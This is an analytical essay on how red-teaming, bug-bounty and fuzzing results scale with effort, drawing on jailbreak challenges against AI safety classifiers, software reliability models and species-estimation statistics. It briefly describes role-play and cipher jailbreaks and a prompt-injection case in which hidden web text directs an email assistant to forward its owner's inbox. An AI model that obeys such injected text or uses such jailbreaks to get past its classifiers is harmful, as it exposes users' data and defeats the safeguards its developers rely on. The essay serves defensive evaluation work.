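# How the returns on human adversarial effort scale with time, team size and collaboration

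## What counts as effort, and what counts as a result

Adversarial effort is work that people do to make a system fail. Security researchers do it to software, game players do it to chess and Go programs, and testers do it to AI models, usually so that the owner can fix a weakness before somebody exploits it. Whoever funds the work wants to know how the results change with the amount of effort. For example, if a team attacks a model for 1,000 hours and finds nothing, or finds five flaws, the funder wants to know what to expect from the next 1,000 hours, and whether ten times as many people would find ten times as much.

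In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded one of Anthropic's Claude models with classifiers, which are separate models that read its inputs and outputs and block harmful material. They invited 405 people to get past the classifiers. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had produced the kind of attack that Anthropic most wanted to rule out. How reassuring this is depends on how the researchers counted the hours and what they had decided to accept as a success.

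### The activities

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. A developer might ask chemists to try to get an unreleased model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six industry exercises and about a hundred research papers and found no agreed definition of the term. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) use a separate term, penetration testing, for authorised mock attacks on computer systems and networks.

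A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, covers ways to get around the classifiers. It runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others.

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the organisers set security challenges, and solving one reveals a secret string, the flag, that proves the solution. A challenge might be a mock web shop with a weak login and a flag in its customer database. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses flags to test AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a practice network in which nine flags mark the stages of one long attack. CTF organisers know how many challenges they set, but nobody knows how many flaws a commercial product or an AI model contains.

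A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, the attacker may ask the model to play a character with no rules, then ask that character the forbidden question. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues give the example of "Do Anything Now", a role-play script that anyone could paste in front of a request.

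Prompt injection differs in that the victim is often the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. For example, invisible text on a web page might instruct an email assistant to forward its owner's inbox. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

### Hours, attempts and money

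Person-hours are the most natural unit of effort but the hardest to observe. Sharma and colleagues estimated theirs from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, and got a mean of 4,720 hours with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" in their summary is a cautious figure from the low end of that range. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports 183 active participants over two months, which works out to about 26 hours each at the mean estimate. Logs record only messages, so someone who plans for an evening and types for ten minutes leaves ten minutes of log. Self-reports can correct this only as far as people remember and are honest.

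How much an hour of effort achieves also depends on the attacker's skill. AISI compared two AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and over seven hours on the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Even the ten-minute figure understates the total effort, because the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, and the figure excludes the time spent discovering it.

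Attempts are easier to count because a computer can count them, but researchers still have to choose which ones to include. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)*, a follow-up on the same line of defence, includes only queries from users whose classifier refusal rate was above 5%, to leave out people who had joined the bounty but were using the model for something else. An attempt may also be anything from one careless sentence to the result of a week's preparation. Any success rate should be reported with the number of attempts, because the same defence can have very different rates for one attempt and for several. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts, which would be under 7% per attempt if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

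Effort is hard to measure in money, though money seems the natural unit for a budget-holder. Bounties pay for success, so the sum paid out leaves out the work of everyone who failed, and it can be smallest where the target was hardest and people worked longest. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000, depending on how many questions a participant got answered, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offers up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one public campaign drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, and paid out $55,000, all of it to four teams. Employers know what their salaried red teams cost but rarely publish it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found complete monetary costs for none of the six exercises they examined.

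Two campaigns of equal size in all three units can still differ in yield. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks, or fixed limits on the number of queries. They then simulated 22,500 attacks with an AI attacker, varying only the written instructions. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific, and less often when they defined harm. Because the attacker was an AI, the size of the effect on people is unknown, but instructions probably affect people's results too.

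### Flaws, breaks and the first break

Studies of adversarial effort measure one of three results, and the returns differ for each.

A flaw is a distinct weakness that an attacker can exploit. Counting flaws requires a rule for telling them apart. In software security, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, tell cataloguers to consider whether two problems can be fixed independently. For example, if a program overruns its memory only when an earlier sum has overflowed, the two errors count as one vulnerability.

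The rule is hard to apply to AI models. A role-play jailbreak and a jailbreak written in a cipher look like two flaws, but one round of retraining might fix both, or neither. The CVE rules also advise against cataloguing every way around a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect". Read strictly, that would exclude many of the jailbreaks that get past a safety classifier. Any count of distinct flaws in an AI model therefore depends partly on someone's judgement about which reports to group together.

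A break is one successful attack, and the attack success rate is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts. Many breaks can come from the same flaw. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (2026)* distinguishes a hazard, which is a category of harm such as violent crime, from an attack, which is the mechanism that brings it out, such as role-play or encoding. One role-play script that works for ten hazards gives ten breaks but, on most ways of counting, one flaw. The benchmark also runs every harmful request in its plain form first, as a baseline. This matters because AISI found models that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, and an attacker should get no credit for those answers.

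Each study of universal jailbreaks sets its own pass mark for a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions. No participant got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and none got more than six answered with similar detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used eight questions and set the pass mark at half the unguarded model's score. One report to Sharma and colleagues seemed to meet their pass mark, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report against the classifiers, which is fair in a test of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker could still have benefited from the error.

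Time to first break is the effort spent before the first successful attack on a target. AISI's figures of ten minutes and seven hours are examples. Such times are easy to compare across systems, but each is a single sample, and another expert, or the same one with better luck, might have needed half as long. Attacks can also transfer, meaning that they work on a target or task other than the one they were made for, so a second system may take only minutes to break because of the hours spent on the first. If nobody succeeds, the testers learn only that the time is longer than they spent. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate vulnerabilities open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

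### One campaign, two sets of returns

The following numbers are invented. They continue the case of the team that found five flaws in its first 1,000 hours.

| Block of effort | Breaks | New distinct flaws | Total breaks | Total distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 hours | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Second 1,000 hours | 40 | 2 | 80 | 7 |
| Third 1,000 hours | 40 | 2 | 120 | 9 |
| Fourth 1,000 hours | 40 | 1 | 160 | 10 |

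The last column, plotted against hours, is the discovery curve. Its slope, the discovery rate, falls from five new flaws per 1,000 hours to one. The team still makes 40 breaks in every block because it keeps using what already works. A manager who counted only breaks would think the fourth block was as productive as the first, but the fall in new flaws is a reason to consider stopping. If the first break came at hour 30, the time to first break is 30 hours, however long the team carries on.

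Feffer, Sinha and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful output was easy to elicit there. Harder areas may have gone untested, and a count of breaks would not show this.

### The scaling exponent

Returns to scale describe how output changes when effort is multiplied. A compact way to write them is

output = c × effort^a

where c is a constant that depends on the target and the team, and the exponent a carries the information about scale. Doubling the effort multiplies the output by 2^a, and ten times the effort multiplies it by 10^a.

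When a = 1, returns are constant, and ten times the effort brings ten times the output. When a is below 1, returns diminish. At a = 0.5, double the effort brings 1.4 times the output, and ten times the effort brings only about 3.2 times the output. When a is above 1, returns rise, and at a = 1.5 ten times the effort brings about 32 times the output. Returns can rise when early work makes later work more productive, for example when a team spends its first month building a tool.

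Given two measurements, the exponent a is the logarithm of the ratio of outputs divided by the logarithm of the ratio of efforts. In the invented campaign, effort grows fourfold, from 1,000 to 4,000 hours. Breaks also grow fourfold, so a = 1 for breaks. Distinct flaws double, so a = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 for flaws. The exponent is also the next hour's yield divided by the average hourly yield so far. At a = 0.5 the next hour yields half the average, so someone who budgets using the average will expect twice what that hour yields.

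A scaling exponent applies only to the range over which it was measured, and if a target has a limited number of flaws, the curve must eventually flatten. The exponent also depends on the unit of effort. If a team learns to send more attempts per hour, the same discoveries can show constant returns when effort is measured in hours and falling returns when it is measured in attempts. A team that has found nothing has no exponent, because zero has no logarithm. Its result sets an upper limit on the discovery rate but doesn't show how returns would change with more effort.

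One exponent does not cover both longer work and more people. One person working for 1,000 hours puts in the same number of person-hours as ten people working for 100 hours each. But the ten may produce overlap, the share of findings that someone else has already made independently. They may also share partial results, which turns independent search into pooled search and can raise or lower the yield.

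### The count and the rarest flaw

The manager of a bug bounty pays for each valid report and needs staff to read them all, so the number of distinct flaws is the right measure for that job. Its exponent can be used to estimate roughly how next year's bill will compare with this year's. An attacker, however, needs only one usable flaw, so the defender of a system has to find that particular flaw before the attacker does.

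Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers on this. A large product has 1,000,000 bugs, and each turns up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who has to stop him, has 10,000,000 hours a year. At these rates Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is about 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, a slip that makes Brian's position look better than it is.)

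Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy and finds about 10,000 times as many bugs, so his returns are very nearly constant. A bounty manager would be very pleased with these returns, but they are bad news for Brian. Returns stay constant only while almost every find is new, so nearly all the bugs have yet to be found.

The flaw has to be usable, and Anderson allows that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers to find one in a year, which is still far less effort than Brian's. Brian would do better with a repair that removes a whole class of bugs at once, as a new compiler might do for one common type of memory error.

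AI developers also have to distinguish the number of flaws found from what an attacker can do with them. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak. That jailbreak counts as a single flaw, but anyone who has it can use it to ask the model many harmful questions.

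## Why discovery slows on a fixed target

In the invented campaign, the team found five new flaws in its first 1,000 hours and only one in its fourth 1,000, although it worked just as hard. A simple model produces the same pattern assuming only that the target stays unchanged and that some flaws are harder to find than others. Discovery slows in this model even if nobody gets tired or runs out of ideas.

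### A rate for each flaw

Suppose that a team comes across flaw i at random, on average λ_i times per hour. The chance that the team has still missed the flaw after E hours of effort is exp(−λ_i E), so the chance that it has found the flaw is one minus that. Adding up over all the flaws gives the expected discovery curve:

D(E) = Σ [1 − exp(−λ_i E)]

Its slope, the discovery rate, is:

D′(E) = Σ λ_i exp(−λ_i E)

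Each term in the second sum is a flaw's rate multiplied by the chance that nobody has found it yet. That chance only goes down over time, so the overall discovery rate can only fall.

Suppose a target has three easy flaws and thirty hard ones. The team comes across each easy flaw about once every 50 hours and each hard one about once every 5,000 hours.

| Hours spent | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total found | New flaws per 100 hours at that point |
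|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 0.22 |

The discovery rate falls by nine-tenths in the first 200 hours, then takes until hour 5,000 to fall by another two-thirds. Of the 33 flaws, 29 are still there at hour 200, so a manager who saw only the four discoveries and the steep drop in the rate might wrongly think the target was nearly clean.

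Breaks, meanwhile, continue at a steady 6.6 per 100 hours as long as nobody repairs anything, and the three easy flaws account for nearly all of them. The first break takes about 15 hours on average. Once the owner repairs those three flaws, it takes about 167 hours, roughly eleven times as long, even though thirty flaws remain.

### How the spread of rates sets the shape

If all the flaws turn up at the same rate, the discovery rate decays exponentially. With 33 flaws that each turn up once every 500 hours on average, the discovery rate halves about every 350 hours, and after 2,000 hours the team should expect to have missed fewer than one flaw. This would be convenient for testers, because a drop in the discovery rate would mean that the flaws were running out.

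Now suppose that the rates are spread evenly on a log scale, so that as many flaws turn up once every 10 to 100 hours as once every 100 to 1,000. After E hours, the team has almost certainly found the flaws with rates well above 1/E and missed those with rates well below it. Its new finds come from the band around 1/E. When the effort doubles, this band moves down by a factor of two but still contains the same number of flaws. The team therefore finds about the same number of new flaws with each doubling of effort, and the discovery rate is proportional to 1/E.

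If the number of flaws per unit of rate is k/λ, the sum for the discovery rate becomes the integral over λ of λ × (k/λ) × exp(−λE), which is k/E. The discovery curve therefore grows as k times the natural logarithm of E. With ten flaws in each tenfold range of λ, k is about 4.3, and the team finds about three new flaws between hours 1,000 and 2,000 and about three more between hours 10,000 and 20,000.

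If there are more flaws at the low rates than an even spread would give, discovery decays more slowly than 1/E.

| Spread of rates | Discovery rate after effort E | Effect of doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | falls exponentially | soon adds almost nothing |
| Even on a log scale (density k/λ) | k/E | adds 0.69k flaws each time |
| Tilted to low rates (density proportional to 1/λ^1.5) | proportional to 1/√E | multiplies the total by 1.4 each time |

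The last row is the invented campaign, with its scaling exponent of 0.5. With that spread of rates, each step down by a factor of ten in rate holds about 3.2 times as many flaws as the step before it. Under the 1/E law, the exponent falls as the total number of flaws found grows. If the team has found 30 flaws and k is 4.3, the exponent is 4.3/30, or about 0.14.

### The 1/E law in software testing

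Engineers found the 1/E pattern decades ago in studies of software reliability growth, the fall in a program's failure rate as its developers remove faults. If the developers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, every failure is a new discovery, so the failure rate equals the discovery rate.

E. N. Adams made the first measurements, using the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). His data are unusual because they include a proper measure of effort. Most collections of reported faults don't record how much the software was used, but IBM had the figures because it charged by machine use (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). The rates at which faults caused errors varied enormously. About a third of the faults in the large systems studied each caused an error only about once in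 5,000 years of execution (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*).

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, credit Adams with finding that the chance of failure on the t-th test of a large system falls as k/t. They set out to explain why, since the chance of failure from any single bug should fall exponentially. Using mathematics borrowed from thermodynamics, they first show that the failure rate cannot exceed k/t for some constant k smaller than the initial number of bugs. They then argue that a large system stays close to this limit from when the tests outnumber the original bugs until they approach the number of possible inputs. The second step is looser than the first, because they treat any very slow drift away from k/t as if it were constant. It also requires many bugs. With few,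 such as the 33 in the table, the curve has steps and plateaus.

Brady and colleagues read Adams's own tables as showing a density of rates λ near 1/λ^1.5 at the higher rates and 1/λ at the lower ones. In such a system, a tester's finds would grow roughly as the square root of effort at first, and later only as its logarithm. Anyone who fitted an exponent to the early period and extrapolated it would overestimate later finds.

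Littlewood and Strigini give the failure times for a command and control system under test. Failures 41 to 50 took 3,709 units of running time, and failures 121 to 130 took 17,879. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew 11.7-fold while the number of failures grew 3.25-fold. If each failure exposed a new fault, the number of faults found grew as running time to the power 0.48, so discovery slowed less than the 1/E law predicts.

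In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) used a shorter argument to derive a ceiling on the expected failure rate. A fault with rate λ contributes λ exp(−λt) to that rate after time t. This contribution is small when λ is large, because testers have probably removed the fault already, and when λ is small, because the fault rarely shows up. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.72. N faults can therefore contribute at most N/(et), whatever their rates are. For the target with 33 flaws, the ceiling at hour 1,000 is 1.2 new flaws per 100 hours, compared with 0.49 in the table.

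When all the rates are equal, the true figure reaches the ceiling, but only at one moment. If the rates are spread evenly on a log scale over five factors of ten, the true figure is about a quarter of the ceiling. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later proposed that the structure of programs naturally produces a nearly log-normal spread, which is a bell curve on a log scale. The spread is almost even near the top of the curve, so the 1/E law would hold there but fail in the tails.

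The field evidence for the ceiling is decent. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times to failure were consistent with it. A telephone switch sometimes did more than ten times better than the ceiling required, then got worse, apparently when new sites began to use it in new ways. But Bishop and Bloomfield, like a red team, didn't know the total number of faults, N, for the field data, so they guessed that it was one and a half times the number of known faults.

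### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they sample insects in a forest and want to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each test input as a captured insect and the behaviour it triggers as the species. In red-teaming, each report would be an insect and the flaw behind it would be the species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already discovered contain almost all the information about the undiscovered ones.

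Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is about equal to the share of reports so far that describe a flaw reported only once. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The reason is that, in a randomly ordered pile of n + 1 reports, the last report is new exactly when its flaw appears only once in the pile. The chance that the last report is new therefore equals the expected share of reports whose flaw appears once. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, shows algebraically that both quantities equal the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all flaws, where p is the share of reports that a flaw accounts for. A tester has only n reports, so the estimate is very slightly high.

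Suppose a bounty has received 50 reports covering 30 distinct flaws, of which 20 were reported once, 6 twice and 4 more often. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of flaws reported once by the total number of reports, so the next report has about a 20/50, or 40%, chance of revealing a new flaw. So far, 30 of the 50 reports, or 60%, have revealed one. Dividing 40% by 60% gives a scaling exponent of about 0.67, with effort measured in reports.

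A second estimate, by the statistician Anne Chao, is for the number of flaws that nobody has reported. Let f0, f1 and f2 be the numbers of flaws reported zero times, once and twice. In the mixture-of-rates model, the expected values always satisfy f1² ≤ 2 × f0 × f2, with equality when all the rates are the same. The estimate for f0 is therefore at least f1²/(2 × f2). Here that is 400/12, or about 33 unreported flaws, for a total of at least 63. This is only a lower bound because a thousand further flaws that each turn up once in a million hours would not show up in 50 reports.

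The 40% is the number needed to decide whether to keep the bounty open for another month, but for anyone worried about a patient attacker, the 33 matters more, as does the fact that it is a minimum.

A third formula, by Good and Toulmin, forecasts how many new flaws further reports will bring. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, note that it works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. If, in the 50 reports, two of the four remaining flaws have three reports each and the other two have six each, the forecast for the next 50 reports is 20 − 6 + 2 − 2, or 14 new flaws, which is plausible. For the next 100 reports, the formula gives −96, which is impossible.

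### How far to trust the estimates

Böhme tried the first two estimates on AFL, a widely used fuzzer, which is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. He ran it for a week on a library that decodes JPEG images. The "species" were execution paths, the different routes an input can take through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them hit by only one input and 70 by two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about a tenth of that.

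The alternative, judging by the time since the last discovery, did much worse. At 12 hours AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, and at 24 hours only 31 seconds, even though discovery had become ten times slower. This measure could change by up to four orders of magnitude several times a minute, so a long gap since the last discovery is a poor reason for a team to stop.

The estimate of the total was less steady. Chao's formula estimated about 6,370 paths at 12 hours, about 5,200 at 24 hours, and 5,408 at the end of the week, when AFL had found 5,392. The first estimate was too high, although the formula is meant to give a lower bound, and the second was lower than the number AFL eventually found. The bound holds for expected values and fixed rates, but AFL's rates change because it builds new inputs from old ones that reached new code. AFL also found no crashes all week, so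 the exercise tested how well the formulas predict paths, not vulnerabilities.

Samples of jailbreak reports are far smaller. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good–Turing to facts in training data, quotes a bound on the estimator's error that holds for any distribution of rates. For 50 reports at 95% confidence, the bound is ±0.74, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.4. Reducing it to ±0.1 would take about 2,600 reports. Typical errors are smaller than this bound, but an estimate from 50 reports is still imprecise.

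For AI models, how reports are grouped probably matters even more than the sample size. If a reviewer decides that five of the 20 flaws seen once are variants of the most frequently reported flaws, the estimated chance of a new flaw drops from 40% to 30%, and Chao's bound drops from 33 to 19. A bounty that pays only the first reporter discourages others from reporting a known flaw, which makes flaws look rarer than they are and pushes both estimates up. A jailbreak that spreads on social media has the opposite effect, because it brings in many reports that aren't independent.

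Recent work on language models has mostly used these estimators to estimate things other than flaws. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model knows. *Forking* uses Good–Turing to predict how often a context in new text is followed by something that never followed it in training. The predictions tracked how this rate varied with the context's frequency, but were too low overall.

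Vipulanandan and colleagues took 15 answers from one model to a question about which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers had six distinct meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. From these counts, Good–Turing gives a 20% chance that the next answer has a new meaning. This is close to the true figure of 21% that they assumed, but the match proves little because they chose that figure themselves. The example is more useful as a warning about Chao's formula, which estimates 2.25 unseen meanings when they had assumed 21, each with a 1% chance. Their own method moves the Good–Turing estimate towards 50% when most of the evidence comes from items seen only once. In 360 experiments on synthetic data and ordinary text, it helped most when samples were small and many items were rare, as is likely in a set of jailbreak reports.

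### The exponential cost of new vulnerabilities

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested the 1/E pattern on a much larger scale, using AFL and a second fuzzer, LibFuzzer. Their tests covered almost 300 open-source programs and took more than four years of processor time. To count vulnerabilities, they ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, and repeated this 20 times.

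They simulated the extra machines from the log of a single run, dividing every time stamp by eight to represent eight machines. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead, so it favours large fleets.

The number of additional vulnerabilities grew almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines, with a straight line explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. This relationship is equivalent to the 1/E law. Böhme and Falk call it an "exponential cost" because each further vulnerability found in the same period requires multiplying the number of machines. If each one requires twice as many machines as the last, for example, finding ten more requires 1,024 times as many.

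Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes fewer extra machines than finding new ones. With 512 machines, the time needed to find what one machine had found fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. This result comes from dividing the time stamps by 512, so it assumes perfect sharing between machines rather than testing it.

The vulnerability result is also limited, because LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run could contribute only one find, and the curve pools 25 programs. It shows that some programs are much harder to crash than others, but not how flaws are spread within one program, which is what the owner of a single target wants to know. The code coverage data come from single programs and follow the same line for most of them. On three of six larger programs, AFL did worse than the line. On one of the two measures, 64 simulated machines covered no more of the code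 of Wireshark, a network tool, than eight did.

Some of this should also apply to people. Discovery slows in the model because easy flaws are found first, which happens in any search where flaws differ in difficulty and the searcher's rate of finding each one stays constant. The command and control data, which did not come from fuzzing, show a similar slowdown.

The exact law is less likely to carry over to people. A fuzzer can try nearly the same input a million times, whereas a person remembers what failed and tries something else, or abandons the approach. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their result, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann objected that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, because a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its input format covers more code with a fraction of the computation. In the model's terms, a better method raises many of the λ_i at once,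 and inventing better methods is a large part of what human experts do.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compare the two kinds of search by modeling the discovery rate as proportional to 1/t^α. Using earlier studies, they put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for the crowd in a bug bounty. An α of 1 would match the 1/E law, so the discovery rate falls faster for their fuzzers than for Böhme and Falk's, while the crowd keeps finding bugs for much longer. However, the bounty figure is based on calendar time, and a crowd's size and membership can change from week to week.

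### Where the model fails

The model assumes that the rate at which an attacker finds each flaw stays constant, but attackers learn. Discovery can slow in much the same way even when they do. Suppose the rates are spread evenly on a log scale and the attacker's speed grows in proportion to the hours already worked. Effective effort then grows as the square of the hours, and each doubling of hours brings twice as many new flaws as it would without learning. The overall discovery rate still falls in inverse proportion to the hours worked. To keep it from falling, the attacker's speed would have to grow exponentially.

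Insight can help more than speed, because a single idea may expose many flaws at once. An attacker who discovers that a safety classifier can't decode a certain cipher can reach a whole new group of weaknesses. Böhme's fuzzer made a similar jump on the image library. After ten minutes it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for minute 15 was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In Böhme and Falk's longest runs, three months on an XML library, discovery followed one straight line against the logarithm of effort, then rose unexpectedly and followed another. Neither Good–Turing nor Chao's formula could have predicted these jumps, because both rely on the rates that applied during sampling.

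Flaws that tend to be found together cause a milder problem. If each flaw's discovery rate is unchanged, the average discovery curve stays the same, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. But individual campaigns vary much more around that average. One team may find eight related flaws in an afternoon while an equally good team finds none in a month, and a funder usually sees only one campaign.

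The rates also depend on who is searching. Brady and colleagues observe that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that another tester given the same software often finds a number of important bugs quite quickly. In their model, the constant k depends on how much of the space of possible inputs the testers explore. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an AI model's measured rate of harmful output likewise depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. A flat discovery curve may therefore mean only that one team has found all it can with its methods. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Zechariah Clark and colleagues report evidence that teams of bug-hunters do better when they search broadly first, which is what one would expect if discovery is fastest at the start of work on each new target.

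Finally, the target changes, usually because the owner repairs it. The reliability models allow for this as long as each repair removes one fault and leaves the others alone. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that an occasional bad repair makes little difference in the long run, since the new fault it introduces will also come under the ceiling after enough testing. Retraining an AI model is a much bigger change. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system that red-teams a language model and then repairs it. In the first round, 63.5% of its attempts found a vulnerability, and in a second round on the repaired model, 4.3% did. The remaining failures involved more complex reasoning and more requests whose harmfulness was debatable. The repair had changed the rates of many flaws at once, including some nobody had reported, so a count of flaws seen only once in the first round would give no usable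 estimate for the second.

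## What another hour from the same person buys

In the previous section's model, an attacker has the same chance of finding a given flaw in every hour. But people attacking an unfamiliar system work in stages. They spend the first hours learning how it is laid out, then try methods that have worked elsewhere, and then have to invent new ones. The value of the fiftieth hour compared with the fifth depends on which stage the attacker has reached.

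### Effort to breach

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring a system's security by the effort an attacker needs to breach it. The ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US government's "Orange Book", mostly graded the safeguards designers had built in, so a buyer couldn't learn from them how long the system would withstand attack. Reliability engineers already had a comparable measure for machines, the running time before a failure.

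Running time doesn't work as a measure for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with effort, which for them included money, skill and practice on other systems as well as hours. A bribe is an extreme case, since the attacker expends all the effort at once.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, two functions describe the system:

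R(e) = P(E > e)

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

R(e) is the chance that the system survives effort e, and f is the probability density of E. The hazard, h(e), is the rate of success at effort e for an attacker who hasn't succeeded yet. When effort is measured in hours and the hazard is small, the hazard is roughly that attacker's chance of success in the next hour.

If the hazard is a constant λ, the probability of no breach after effort e is R(e) = exp(−λe), and the average effort to breach is 1/λ. With λ at 0.05 per hour, an attacker needs 20 hours on average, and one who has already failed for 40 hours still needs another 20. If attackers are also independent and equally able, one person working for 100 hours has the same chance of a breach as 100 people working for an hour each. Littlewood and colleagues wondered whether this equivalence was reasonable.

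Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons for the hazard to rise or fall. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard should fall as those run out. But attackers also learn from failure, which should raise it. For example, someone guessing among 1,000 equally likely passwords has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess, but a 1 in 100 chance after 900 different wrong guesses. The two effects might roughly cancel out. They also allowed that R(e) might never reach zero, in which case some attacks would never succeed, however long they went on. The average effort to breach would then be infinite, and an average taken from successful attacks would not account for the rest.

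A system's owner may see a constant hazard even if no single attacker's hazard is constant. When many attackers arrive in turn and each leaves after a few hours, the owner faces only people in their early hours.

### Students against a university network

Littlewood and Brocklehurst then joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg for a pilot experiment in which volunteers attacked a network of 22 Sun workstations in daily use. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the experiment. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts on the network. Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 sent in at least one report during the seven-week experiment.

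Participants logged their own working time on forms, which they filled in before, during and after each attack, with another for each breach. The system recorded more than 73,000 of their commands, but most came from programs running automatically, so only the forms could show how long people had worked. The forms were unreliable because some students counted planning time and others counted only time at the keyboard. Those who worked on several attacks at once also found it hard to divide up their hours.

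Olovsson and colleagues also found no clear way to combine machine time and human work into a single measure of effort. One student ran a password-guessing program for about 24 hours on 22 workstations, or about 528 machine-hours, and it revealed seven passwords. The student's own work was mostly setting the program up and checking the results.

About two-thirds of the attack methods were standard ones. Nine students tried restarting a workstation in a mode that gives full control to whoever is sitting at it, and all nine succeeded. Seven of them went on to take over the whole network. One student knew the restart trick existed but had to search the manuals to find out how to do it, and took much longer than most of the others.

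Two students tried the less routine method of planting a fake version of the command that lists files. One had shown that the method would work but hadn't caught anybody. The other was still waiting for a victim when the experiment ended.

A later experiment also used undergraduates and a networked system. In Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, and again in Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, the two Chalmers researchers divided the attacking process into three phases:

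- In the learning phase, breaches are rare and come mostly from luck.
- In the standard attack phase, the attacker tries known methods, and breaches are much more likely.
- In the innovative attack phase, the known methods have run out, and the chance of success falls again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate. A doctoral thesis on the experiments, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), reports that most attacks belonged to this phase, but describes an exponential distribution only as "not improbable". A small sample can easily pass such a test even if the rate drifts. The researchers also derived the phases from these experiments, so the steady rate may partly reflect where they drew the boundaries.

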